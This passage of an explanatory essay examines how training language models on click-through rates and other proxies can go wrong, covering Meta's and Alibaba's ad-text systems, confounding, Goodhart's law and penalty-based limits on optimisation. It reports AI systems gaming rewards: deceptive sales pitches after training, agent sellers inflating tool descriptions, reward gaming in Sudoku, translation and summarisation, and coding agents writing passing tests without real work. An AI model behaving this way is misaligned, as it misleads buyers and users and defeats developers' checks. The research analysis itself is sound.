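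The test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave some of them AdLlama and the rest a version of the same model that had only learned to imitate good adverts. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher CTR, roughly 3.3 percent compared with 3.1 percent. The uncertainty in that increase is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to about 13 percent, calculated from the standard error that Jiang and colleagues report.

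Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their adverts (19.9 on average, against 16.8), while the number of adverts stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. It's also some evidence that the model didn't fail grossly, since an advertiser who sells garden furniture would notice if every suggestion was about layoffs at Google, and wouldn't pick one. In the marketplace in the last section, nobody reviewed the model's titles in this way before buyers saw them.

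Advertisers know whether a claim about their product is true, but they also gain if an exaggeration brings in customers, so they are not a neutral check on accuracy. Only a careful advertiser would reject "the best mattress in America". The researchers didn't include advertisers' approval in the reward, though they suggest doing so in future by weighting each text's CTR by the chance that an advertiser would choose it.

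Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that CTR is a proxy for their true goal, the conversion rate, or purchases per showing. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that conversion figures are too noisy. That is a sensible reason to train on clicks, but it doesn't justify their claim of a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, because their main results include no purchase figures. If the additional clicks came from people who looked and left, advertisers gained little from them. Jiang and colleagues list creativity, variety and following the advertiser's instructions as other qualities that future versions should take into account, but they don't mention accuracy.

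The closest real counterpart to the running example comes from Alibaba's shopping sites, where Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write titles for items in adverts. They describe their method, CTOP, in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*.

The researchers first used the model to generate five titles for each of 200,000 items. For each title, they gave the model a successful title for a similar item, and it imitated the style. The platform then showed these million titles to shoppers for two weeks, alongside the titles that people had written for the same items. Whenever a generated title got a higher click-through rate than the human one, the researchers paired the two for training. They used 500,000 such pairs to train the model to favour the winners through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs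 without a separate reward model.

The main difficulty was that most items had few views in two weeks, so a title could easily win by luck. In an early attempt with 50,000 pairs, the trained model's titles beat the human ones for only 42.1 percent of items. To reduce the role of luck, the researchers ran the whole test twice at the same time, on separate groups of shoppers. A pair counted fully in training if the same title won in both groups, and half as much if not. Pairs in which the winner was far ahead also counted more.

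They tested the result on a million new items, again for two weeks, against human-written titles:

| Method | Items where the generated title won | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions, no training | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating one successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the winning titles | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| CTOP | 60.2% | +4.76% |

The first row shows why companies use click training. Without it, the language model's titles did almost 10 percent worse than human-written ones. When the platform adopted CTOP for all its traffic, from late 2024, the gain over human titles was smaller, at 1.11 percent. Revenue per thousand showings rose by 1.02 percent.

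That revenue gain may not show that buyers were satisfied. If advertisers pay the platform for each click, its revenue rises with clicks whether or not anybody buys anything, and the gains in revenue and clicks are nearly the same size. Chen and colleagues' main results do not include returns, complaints or accuracy checks.

They describe the human titles as often informative but stuffed with keywords and hard to read. The generated ones are short and lively, and some address a particular type of customer or lead with a benefit. Shoppers may well be better off with titles they can read, but they may also lose details such as the size, material and model number, which a string of keywords can include. A short title that leaves out "torn lining" contains no false statement, so a grounding check that looks only for unsupported claims would pass it.

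### What a rise in clicks leaves open

The live tests differ in what the companies rewarded and in what else they measured.

| System | What training or selection favoured | Change in CTR | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGen (Bie and colleagues) | Imitating well-received notifications, then picking the one with the best predicted clicks | +14.08% on replaced notifications | Daily users +0.067% |
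| AdLlama (Jiang and colleagues) | High predicted clicks, with penalties for length and for moving away from the starting model | +6.7% | Versions per advertiser +18.5%, number of adverts unchanged |
| CTOP (Chen and colleagues) | Titles that beat human ones in live click tests | +1.11% on full traffic | Revenue per thousand showings +1.02% |

These percentages shouldn't be ranked, because each company compared its model with something different. PushGen's output replaced that of an older language model, AdLlama was tested against a model trained by imitation, and CTOP was tested against human writers.

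A modest rise in clicks is compatible with either a gain or a loss for buyers. In the "like new" example, clicks rose by 41 percent, more than in any of the results here, while value fell to zero. Suppose that training in that marketplace had raised clicks by only 6.7 percent, the same as AdLlama's gain. Adding "like new" to about 95 more of the 1,000 listings would produce that rise. If all 95 were good items whose sellers had left the phrase out, value would rise from 4.4 to about 4.8. If all 95 were worn items, value would fall to about 3.5 with the same rise in clicks.

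This doesn't show that Meta's or Alibaba's text was misleading. Much of what makes an advert attractive is harmless, such as putting the main point first, and a model can learn that from clicks. Both companies also trained fairly cautiously. AdLlama had one round of training, on old data and with a KL penalty, and CTOP went through its pairs once. Corbitt says his titles were also fine for 1,000 steps, so training may have stopped before any similar problem appeared in these models. A company could check whether training made its text misleading by having people compare a few hundred texts from before and after training with the products.

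Nobody can estimate from these cases how often click training goes wrong, because companies have more reason to publish a method that raised clicks than one that filled their site with false titles. Each of these three papers has authors from the company that built the system. Corbitt's story is public partly because it was a harmless test and makes a good anecdote, and Bie and colleagues mention their trouble with reinforcement learning in a paper about something that worked.

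### Sellers in competition

So far each case has involved one developer and one reward. On a marketplace, sellers also compete, and a seller with an honest title may lose customers to one with a bolder title. Two studies have looked at how language models behave under this competitive pressure.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models write sales pitches for products and used other language models to play the customers. They then trained the sellers on the simulated customers' reactions, without using any real clicks or purchases. In the result they highlight, sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing rose by 14 percent. To measure deception, the researchers had another language model judge whether each pitch misrepresented its product.

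Unlike the company tests, that study measures whether the text became less true as it became more persuasive. One weakness is that its simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time, as real buyers can. The 14 percent is also a relative increase. If 10 in every 100 pitches were misleading before training, about 11 would be afterwards, which is a much milder result than the layoffs headline.

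*Toolflation* (October 2026) suggests that sellers can inflate their claims without any training on sales. AI agents that had not been fine-tuned acted as sellers of tools and could rewrite the tools' descriptions. In the market run with one of the models, 41 percent of tasks succeeded, compared with 94 percent when the sellers were instructed to be honest.

This isn't strictly reward misspecification in training, because no reward was changing the models. It resembles the earlier case of the customer service model, which could exploit a scoring rule while in use. But one instruction produced a strikingly large improvement, so the sellers evidently could describe their tools well enough for the market to work.

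A marketplace could get the same result by telling its title writer to be honest, if the model hasn't been trained on clicks. But if the developer then rewards clicks, training could weaken the model's obedience to that instruction, as it weakened the sellers' restraint.

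## Why does a proxy agree with the goal in past data and part from it later?

A developer who checks old click logs before training may well find that the titles people clicked also served buyers, as the inspectors would have found in the "like new" marketplace. That agreement can fail after training for at least five reasons: confounding, a misleading cause, missing information, shift and response. Any of them can produce the same bad title, but each produces a different pattern in the data.

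### Confounding

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, gives the hypothetical example of Airbnb training a model to write listing titles that win reservations. Past listings with "affordable" in the title did well because cheap places get more bookings. The model may learn that the word itself wins bookings, and then call a luxury riverside property an "Affordable log chalet".

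The price is a *confounder*, a third factor that produced both the wording and the outcome. Suppose 500 cheap listings get 10 bookings per 100 views, 500 expensive ones get 4, and titles make no difference. Hosts put "affordable" in 60 percent of cheap titles and 2 percent of expensive ones. Listings with the word average 9.8 bookings per 100 views, and listings without it average 5.7. A reward model whose only input is the title will predict about four more bookings per 100 views when the title includes the word, although the whole difference comes from the price.

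The site could use this correlation to choose which listings to promote. Promoting listings with "affordable" in the title would bring more bookings because those places are cheap, but adding the word to a title brings none because the price stays the same. Loghmani uses the term *causal Goodhart* for this failure, in which a model optimises a signal that correlates with the outcome in past data but doesn't cause it.

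A popular author can be a confounder too. If a well-known programmer gives her posts one-word titles and her followers upvote everything she writes, a model trained on those votes may start writing one-word titles for everyone's posts.

A fairly clear sign of confounding is that the wording's advantage disappears among listings with the same price, or posts by the same author. Confounding also creates a prediction gap, where the reward model predicts more bookings for the new titles but the increase doesn't happen.

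Loghmani tested whether a language model would pick up such a pattern from answers on Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about university life. Answers posted there on Mondays score higher than answers posted on Fridays. This is probably because more people visit early in the week, since questions show the same weekly pattern in both scores and views. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small model in two stages. The model was first trained to imitate the answers, and then to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair, using DPO, the same method used for Alibaba's title writer.

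The pairs favored Monday answers only slightly. When exactly one of the two answers came from a Monday, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times. Yet "Happy" appeared in 1.1 percent of the model's answers before any fine-tuning, 13.7 percent after imitation alone, and 21.2 percent after DPO. "Monday" rose less, from 9.1 percent after imitation to 11.8 percent after DPO. Much of the increase in "Happy" therefore seems to come from answers that don't contain "Monday", and the weekday pattern doesn't obviously explain those.

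A second experiment measured how much a model can learn from past data despite such problems. Upworthy, an American media site, ran thousands of A/B tests that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. Loghmani trained one reward model on pairs of headlines from these tests and another on a single headline from each test with its CTR, which is all that a site without A/B tests would have. Both models then predicted the winners of tests left out of their training data.

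The model trained on A/B tests scored 0.82 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The one trained on single headlines scored 0.74, so the old logs were still useful. Confounding may explain part of the difference, since Upworthy's average CTR varied a lot from month to month. But the weaker model was also trained on only about 26 percent as many headlines, and it learned to predict a click rate instead of comparing two headlines. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

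The experiment also showed that past data can mislead a developer who is tuning a reward model. Loghmani varied a penalty that discourages the model from relying heavily on any pattern. The best setting for predicting clicks in held-out past data was 18,000, but the best setting for picking A/B winners was 50,000. A developer with only past data would have chosen the weaker penalty and kept more of the patterns that don't carry over.

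### Correcting for a known confounder

Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that an outcome is the sum of the title's effect, the confounder's effect and random noise. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the confounder contributed to each past outcome.
2. Subtract that amount.
3. Train the reward model on what remains.

In the "affordable" example, subtracting the effect of price would leave all listings with the same adjusted outcome, and the word would earn nothing.

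The estimate in the first step is difficult when the confounder and the wording are closely related. Loghmani uses an *instrumental variable*, which changes the confounder and affects the outcome only through it. If the confounder is the price of a holiday let, the instrument might be a local tax that hosts pass on to guests.

Loghmani tested the method on sports headlines with simulated engagement scores. Each score was the sum of the headline's positivity, a tenth of the topic's popularity, and noise. East Coast teams were the most popular and West Coast teams the least. A good model should therefore write positive headlines without naming teams more often than the articles call for.

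In one version, popularity was unrelated to positivity. In the other, sad stories were more popular, and popularity was 10.5 points lower for each point of positivity. A tenth of that difference, 1.05 points, counted toward the score, slightly outweighing the one point that positivity added directly. Positive headlines therefore had slightly lower scores in the data, although making any given headline more positive would have raised its score.

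| Training | Positivity, unrelated popularity | East Coast mentions | Positivity, related popularity | East Coast mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.476 | 613 | 0.476 | 613 |
| True positivity plus noise | 0.881 | 466 | 0.881 | 466 |
| Raw scores | 0.727 | 1,190 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| Raw scores, popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 499 | 0.521 | 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 531 | 0.850 | 490 |

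(Mentions are out of 3,000 headlines, averaged over five runs for the models trained on a reward.)

Training on raw scores nearly doubled the mentions of East Coast teams in both versions. Giving the reward model the topic's popularity as an extra input worked well when popularity was unrelated to positivity and badly when it was related. In principle, it should have worked in both cases, because positive headlines score higher at any given level of popularity. So adding the price to the reward model's inputs may not be enough to solve the problem.

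DeconfoundLM did well in both versions, but the conditions were favourable because the confounder was known and recorded, and its effect was added to the score, as the method assumes. Loghmani did not test the correction on real data, because nobody knows the right answer there. For example, Upworthy's monthly changes may partly reflect changes of editor, which would also affect the headlines. On a marketplace, a seller's skill at photography could influence both wording and clicks without being recorded in any database.

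### A misleading cause survives a randomised test

A/B tests remove confounding without anyone having to identify the confounder. The site takes one listing, writes two titles and decides at random which one each visitor sees. Because the groups are random and see the same price, photo and seller, any difference in clicks must come from the titles, given enough visitors. If "affordable" has no effect of its own, adding it to a title won't raise clicks in the test.

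But the test measures the effect on clicks, which may not be what the developer wants to improve. Suppose a seller has an empty box for a games console. "Games console, original box" will probably get more clicks than "Empty box for games console" because some visitors expect to find a console inside. The wording causes the extra clicks by misleading visitors, not by suiting buyers better. A larger test would only make the marketplace more certain that the misleading title gets more clicks.

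Kuaishou's PushGen team found that clicks favoured celebrity names even when it compared notifications for the same video. The Upworthy experiment has the same limit, because a model that scores 0.82 is good at picking the headline that more people clicked, whether or not the story matched the headline.

When listing titles are randomly assigned, a rise in clicks without a matching rise in purchases that buyers keep is a sign that the titles are misleading buyers.

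A title can attract clicks without misleading people. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, say that people often conflate the two, which leads to exaggerated headlines. Their rewriting system uses one model to encourage engaging language and another to discourage clickbait. On a marketplace, adding a jacket's size to its title might even increase sales while reducing clicks, because people it wouldn't fit would stop opening the listing.

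### When the reward model cannot see the item

Suppose the reward model scores only the title. "Solid oak dining table" then gets the same score whether the table is oak or pine. This did little harm in past data, because most sellers wrote "solid oak" only about oak. But a policy trained on this reward gets the same reward for writing "solid oak" about a pine table.

*An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) notes that a mismatch between a headline and its article is a strong indicator of clickbait. A reward model that isn't given the article can't detect that mismatch. A developer can check for this by keeping a listing's title and swapping the item. If the score never changes, the reward model isn't using the item.

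Giving a reward model the item along with the title may not be enough for it to learn to detect unrelated titles. The Hacker News reward model could read each post's text, but few posts in its training data had unrelated titles.

A more basic obstacle with clicks is that visitors decide whether to click before they see the full listing. If the photo doesn't show that the table is pine, they will click on "solid oak", and a reward model should predict those clicks even when it is given the table's true material. More information about the item helps only if the outcome depends on it, as returns depend on what the table is made of. Clicks depend mostly on what visitors think it is made of.

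### New titles and new items

A marketplace that sells clothes and lamps may find that "vintage" in a title brings both clicks and happy buyers. Then it starts selling baby equipment, and the model lists a 30-year-old child's car seat as "Vintage car seat". The reward model's training data included no goods that become less safe with age, so the reward model scored the title as it would a lamp's.

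This is *shift*, a difference between the cases in the past data and those the policy receives or produces. Here the items changed, but training can also change the titles, as with the gibberish title for the wool jacket. Either way, the errors cluster in categories or wordings that were rare in the old data, and fresh data on them should improve the reward model's predictions. If the predictions are already accurate and buyers are still unhappy, shift is not the explanation.

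*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated distribution shift and two other ways a learned reward can go wrong. The experiments used small, specialised models and predate most of today's language models, but they show that a small amount of bad data can be enough to make a reward go wrong.

In one experiment on mislabelled data, researchers trained a model to complete Sudoku grids written as text, using a reward model that estimated whether each grid was valid. Of a million labelled grids, 500 were invalid but labelled valid, and these were the only grids that ended in a 7. The reward model was 99.3 percent accurate on ordinary test data, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. After reinforcement learning, about 85 percent of the policy's grids ended in 7. Judging by the average reward, more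 than 80 percent were valid, but the true figure was always below 15 percent. A model that had only imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7 percent right.

The marketplace equivalent would be a logging fault that records clicks one group of listings never received. It would act much like a confounder, since any wording common in that group would appear to attract more clicks.

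Correct labels can contain accidental patterns too. Pang and colleagues used expert annotations of errors in Chinese-to-English translations to reward a translation model word by word. The experts had marked 98.3 percent of ellipses ("...") as free of error, and over three quarters of the model's translations eventually contained one. In another run, the model overused "conduct", in phrases such as "have been able to conduct the evidence". The word made up only 0.01 percent of the annotated text but was marked correct about 95 percent of the time. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one such word would lead the model to overuse another.

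As an example of shift, they trained a summariser with a reward model for faithfulness to the source articles. The shortest summary in the reward model's data had seven tokens (words or parts of words), but more than 90 percent of the trained summariser's outputs had two or fewer. A summary that short contains almost nothing that could be false, so the reward model's assessment of its faithfulness may even have been accurate, but the summary is useless to a reader.

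Pang and colleagues aimed to show that these failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They used a KL penalty in every experiment, but in several cases it did not prevent the failures.

### When buyers and sellers respond

Even if the titles and items stay the same, people may come to react to them differently. If a model writes "Last one left" on every listing, buyers may learn to ignore the phrase, and rival sellers may start writing "Last one, ends tonight".

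Some of the phrase's effect on clicks disappears as more sellers use it, even if shoppers don't become more sceptical. Suppose a search page shows 10 similar kettles, each shopper clicks on one, and having the phrase in its title makes a kettle twice as likely to be chosen as one without it. If one seller uses the phrase, that kettle's share of clicks rises from 10 percent to 18 percent. If all 10 use it, each is back to 10 percent. An A/B test on a single listing would show a large gain, but most of the extra clicks would be taken from the other nine kettles.

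In a response, the same words on the same kind of item gradually lose their effect, which a developer can check by repeating an old A/B test a few months later. With shift, old titles on familiar items should work as well as before.

### How the causes fit Goodhart's law

The best-known classification of these failures has four categories. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define them by what breaks the relationship between a proxy and a goal:

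- *Regressional*: choosing the highest values of an imperfect proxy also selects for noise.
- *Extremal*: optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the optimiser's own action breaks the relationship.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals breaks it.

The five causes fit this scheme only roughly.

| Cause | Nearest variant | Where the fit is poor |
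|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Causal | If the developer only selects among existing titles, the same mistake counts as regressional or extremal |
| Misleading cause | Causal | The nearest subtype leaves the goal unaffected, but a misleading title harms buyers |
| Missing information | Regressional or extremal | The missing factor is treated as outside influence, but the policy decides whether a title matches its item |
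| Shift | Extremal | New items can arrive without any optimisation |
| Response | Adversarial | Buyers who stop trusting a phrase aren't working against the marketplace |

Of the variants, later work uses the causal one most loosely. Manheim and Garrabrant's version requires an intervention, such as the title writer adding "affordable", as well as an overlooked shared cause. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes this variant as acting on a model that gets the causes wrong, which is closer to Loghmani's usage.

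*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with chatbot answers. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. Good programmers tend to write tests for their code, but an agent can write passing tests without doing the careful work that usually accompanies them.

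None of the five causes corresponds to pure noise, the simplest regressional case. Noise matters on a marketplace because a title with few views can win by luck, as Alibaba's researchers found. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that such cases aren't really examples of Goodhart's law, because the statistical relationship between proxy and goal still holds. The objection seems right about the wording of the law, but a developer who picks titles that won by luck will still find that they do worse than expected.

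The difference between noise and shift matters more in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to the difference between estimating within the range of the data and estimating beyond it. Behaviour can change sharply and with little warning beyond that range, so shift, the extremal variant, is harder to anticipate.

### Treating a step towards the goal as the goal

Developers often choose clicks because a click is a step towards a purchase. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that when training rewards such steps as well as the goal itself, even slightly confusing the two can be disastrous. This problem is closest to a misleading cause, since the policy does produce the rewarded step but doesn't reach the goal.

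The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where the reward is -1, and then the goal, which gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the start.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and an agent trying to leave the common state has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so at each step. An agent that always heads for the goal earns an average of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward is slightly wrong and gives 5 for the intermediate state. Under that reward, repeating the full cycle earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

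Such errors can arise when a reward model learns from human choices, because people often choose what they expect to lead to something good. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the usual way of training a reward model can teach it the expected future reward instead of the reward itself, even with unlimited data. They cite an agent trained on a learned reward for the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

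The result about slight confusion applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their formal definition is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the goal can't be reached often and a useful but unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. Shopping for a sofa is a bit like that, because someone who buys a suitable one may not buy another for 10 years but can click on unsuitable listings all evening before finding it.

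If the reward were each shopper's total clicks over a month, titles that kept people searching could score higher than titles that helped them buy. Rewarding each title for its own click-through rate reduces this danger, because a title that disappoints a shopper gets no credit for the clicks that follow.

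## How far can an imperfect proxy be optimised?

In the example marketplace, unlimited training on clicks put "like new" on every title and reduced value from 4.4 to 0. Developers rarely train that far. A KL penalty stops the policy somewhere between the base model and the highest possible reward, and this example is small enough to calculate exactly where.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

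With the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the base model)

where β sets the penalty's strength. For a single listing, the KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the titles that the policy writes. Here π is the policy's probability for a title and π₀ is the base model's. Each title therefore has a net score of reward − β ln(π/π₀).

At the best policy, all titles for a listing have the same net score. If one title scored higher than another, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the total. Setting every net score equal to the same constant and solving for π gives

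π = π₀ × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy multiplies each title's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

A title with "like new" earns 4 more clicks per 100 views than one without it, so training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(4/β), which is 2.72 at β = 4. The odds for a good item rise from 4:1 to about 11:1, and the chance for a worn item rises from 1 in 25 to about 1 in 10.

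| β | "Like new" on good items | "Like new" on worn items | Clicks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 4% | 5.68 | 4.40 |
| 8 | 87% | 6% | 5.87 | 4.42 |
| 4 | 92% | 10% | 6.04 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 97% | 24% | 6.41 | 3.76 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 69% | 7.38 | 1.52 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 8 | 0 |

Value peaks at a β of about 12, only 0.02 above its starting level, whereas a policy that uses the phrase only on good items would add 0.6. Once β has fallen to about 6, value is back where it started and clicks are up by 4 percent. Any further rise in clicks is overoptimisation, because it leaves buyers worse off than if the developer had never trained the model.

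The penalties that developers use can be much weaker than these. The penalty Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries corresponds to a β of about 0.2 in this example, after adjusting for the spread of the rewards. At that setting, the generated titles would describe practically every worn item as "like new".

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. The title writer here would earn just as many clicks on new listings, but it has become better at the wrong task.

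### What the first small step does

The same formula shows whether a little training will help. When β is very large, exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β, so each title's probability changes by about

π₀ × (reward − average reward for that listing) / β

Multiplying each title's change in probability by its value and adding up the results gives the change in expected value for a listing. This equals 1/β times the covariance of reward and value among the titles the base model might write for that listing. The effect on the whole marketplace is 1/β times the average of these covariances across listings.

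For good items, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 4 × 4, or 2.56. Good items are half of the listings, so they contribute 1.28. For worn items, the phrase raises clicks by 4 but lowers value by 10, so the covariance is 0.04 × 0.96 × 4 × (−10), or −1.54, and they contribute −0.77. The total is 0.51, so a small amount of training raises average value, although buyers of worn items lose from the start.

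The developer who checked the past listings found a much larger covariance of 4.77, and a correlation of 0.73. Most of that covariance, about 4.26, arises because good items had both more clicks and more value than worn ones. Training can't exploit this difference, because a title writer can't change an item's condition. Subtracting the average clicks and value for each kind of item lowers the correlation to 0.23.

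So a correlation pooled across items is the wrong test. If sellers had put "like new" on 7 percent of worn items instead of 4 percent, the pooled correlation would still be a respectable 0.59. But the average covariance within listings would be slightly negative, so even the smallest amount of training on clicks would lower value. A developer needs to compare different titles for the same item, or at least for the same kind of item.

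Passing that test is evidence only about the start of training. Later, the same calculation applies with the current policy's probabilities in place of the base model's. Value starts to fall early because the gains on good items run out while the harm on worn items accelerates. Few improvements remain on good items once nearly all their titles contain the phrase. On worn items, the harm accelerates as the share of titles with the phrase rises towards half, where the covariance is largest.

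Economists met a similar problem in performance pay. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) analysed contracts that pay a worker on some measure other than the employer's real objective. Such contracts generally fail to give the best possible incentives, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. How well they work depends on how the effects of the worker's actions on the measure relate to their effects on the objective. A shop's sales and profits may rise and fall together because of the weather, but the owner can't infer from that what a salesperson on commission will do.

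Baker later described performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk, in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). The distinction fits the decision by Meta's researchers to train on clicks because purchases were too noisy. Purchases are closer to what advertisers want, so they are probably less distorted, but chance affects them more. Collecting more data reduces the noise in purchases but not the distortion in clicks.

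### Is any proxy safe to optimise without limit?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that could never increase while the true reward fell. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

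One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans each room. It can miss an improvement because it ignores the kitchen, but a higher proxy score never goes with a worse result. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms.

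Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If a policy's action probabilities can vary continuously, as a language model's can, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies as equal. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A developer can't avoid this result by considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

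For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't just repeat the true ranking. This applies to a marketplace choosing between ten finished title writers. But the theorem proves only that such a proxy exists. Clicks are hackable even for the short list of policies in the "like new" example, because a policy that puts the phrase on every title gets more clicks than one that uses it only for good items.

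Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since a proxy can be hackable even if training would never find the policies on which the rewards disagree. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would give it no credit for doing so. A hackable proxy therefore won't necessarily cause problems in practice, but it could. They conclude that developers should use a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and validate the policy before deploying it.

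### What a correlation can guarantee

A weaker guarantee is available to a developer who keeps the policy close to the base model. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of a proxy requires a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of distance between policies. For a title writer, it is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over titles sampled from π. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have risen.

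The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio π/π₀ itself, while the KL divergence uses its logarithm. A title that has become 100 times as common counts as about 99 under chi-squared and 4.6 under KL. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalises titles that the base model rarely wrote much more heavily, and a proxy is often least reliable on those titles.

The theorem also suggests maximising the average reward minus a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The penalty is therefore stronger when the correlation is weaker.

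With the pooled correlation of 0.73, this recipe doesn't help the "like new" marketplace. The right-hand side of the bound is negative for every policy except the base model, and the suggested penalty is so strong that the best choice is not to train. This is again because differences between items inflate the standard deviation of clicks, so any gain a title writer can achieve is small relative to it.

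The result is better if the developer first subtracts each kind of item's average clicks and value. This doesn't change the gain from any policy, so the theorem still applies, now with r = 0.23. With the penalty based on the theorem, the policy writes "like new" on every good item and on 9 percent of worn ones. Clicks rise to 6.18 and value to 4.55. A KL penalty that allowed the same number of clicks would leave value at about 4.15, because the phrase would spread to 15 percent of worn items. However, the developer has to know how clicks and value are related within each kind of item. That requires inspections of worn items that sellers oversold, and only 20 of the 1,000 past listings are for such items.

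Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the penalties in experiments. In the traffic simulator, unrestricted training on average speed taught the self-driving cars to block motorway on-ramps. Motorway traffic then moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Both kinds of penalty prevented this.

In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.27 across runs with the KL penalty. Both scores are also for the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward, which a developer can't see in practice.

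The researchers also recommend penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in its actions. Doing so made a large difference to a simulated insulin controller, where slightly smaller doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. It makes no difference for a model that writes one title per listing, because the title doesn't affect which listing comes next.

### Rare titles with enormous rewards

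A KL penalty can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true value and an error, and ask how often the base model's outputs have very large errors. They call the error *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. The sizes of cities and stock-market crashes are often described this way. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as people's heights, the chance of an extreme value falls much faster.

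Suppose a faulty reward model gives a reward of 1,000 to a gibberish title that the base model writes once in a million times. A policy that writes this title 1 percent of the time raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.08. Suppose another title has a reward of 100,000 and the base model writes it once in 10 billion times. Writing it once in 10,000 times also adds about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.001. If the errors are heavy-tailed, there are always rarer titles with even larger rewards, so the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The policy still writes nearly all its titles as the base model would, so it is no more useful.

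Kwa and colleagues prove a much more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and there is no limit to how good an output can be, then weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

Independence is a strong condition, and the researchers say it seems not to hold in practice. It doesn't hold in the "like new" example. Clicks and value there can't take extreme values, so the errors are as light-tailed as they could be. But the oversold titles have both the largest errors and the lowest value, and weakening the penalty takes value to zero.

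Real reward models may not have the catastrophic problem. The researchers examined two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. A search for text that the larger model would overrate found only extremely improbable text with modest rewards. Using the best such text 1 percent of the time would add about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

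The theorem also shows only that disastrous policies exist within the penalty's limits, not that training will find one. Capping the reward rules out the catastrophic case, and a click-through rate is already capped at 100 percent.

### How far do reward models hold up?

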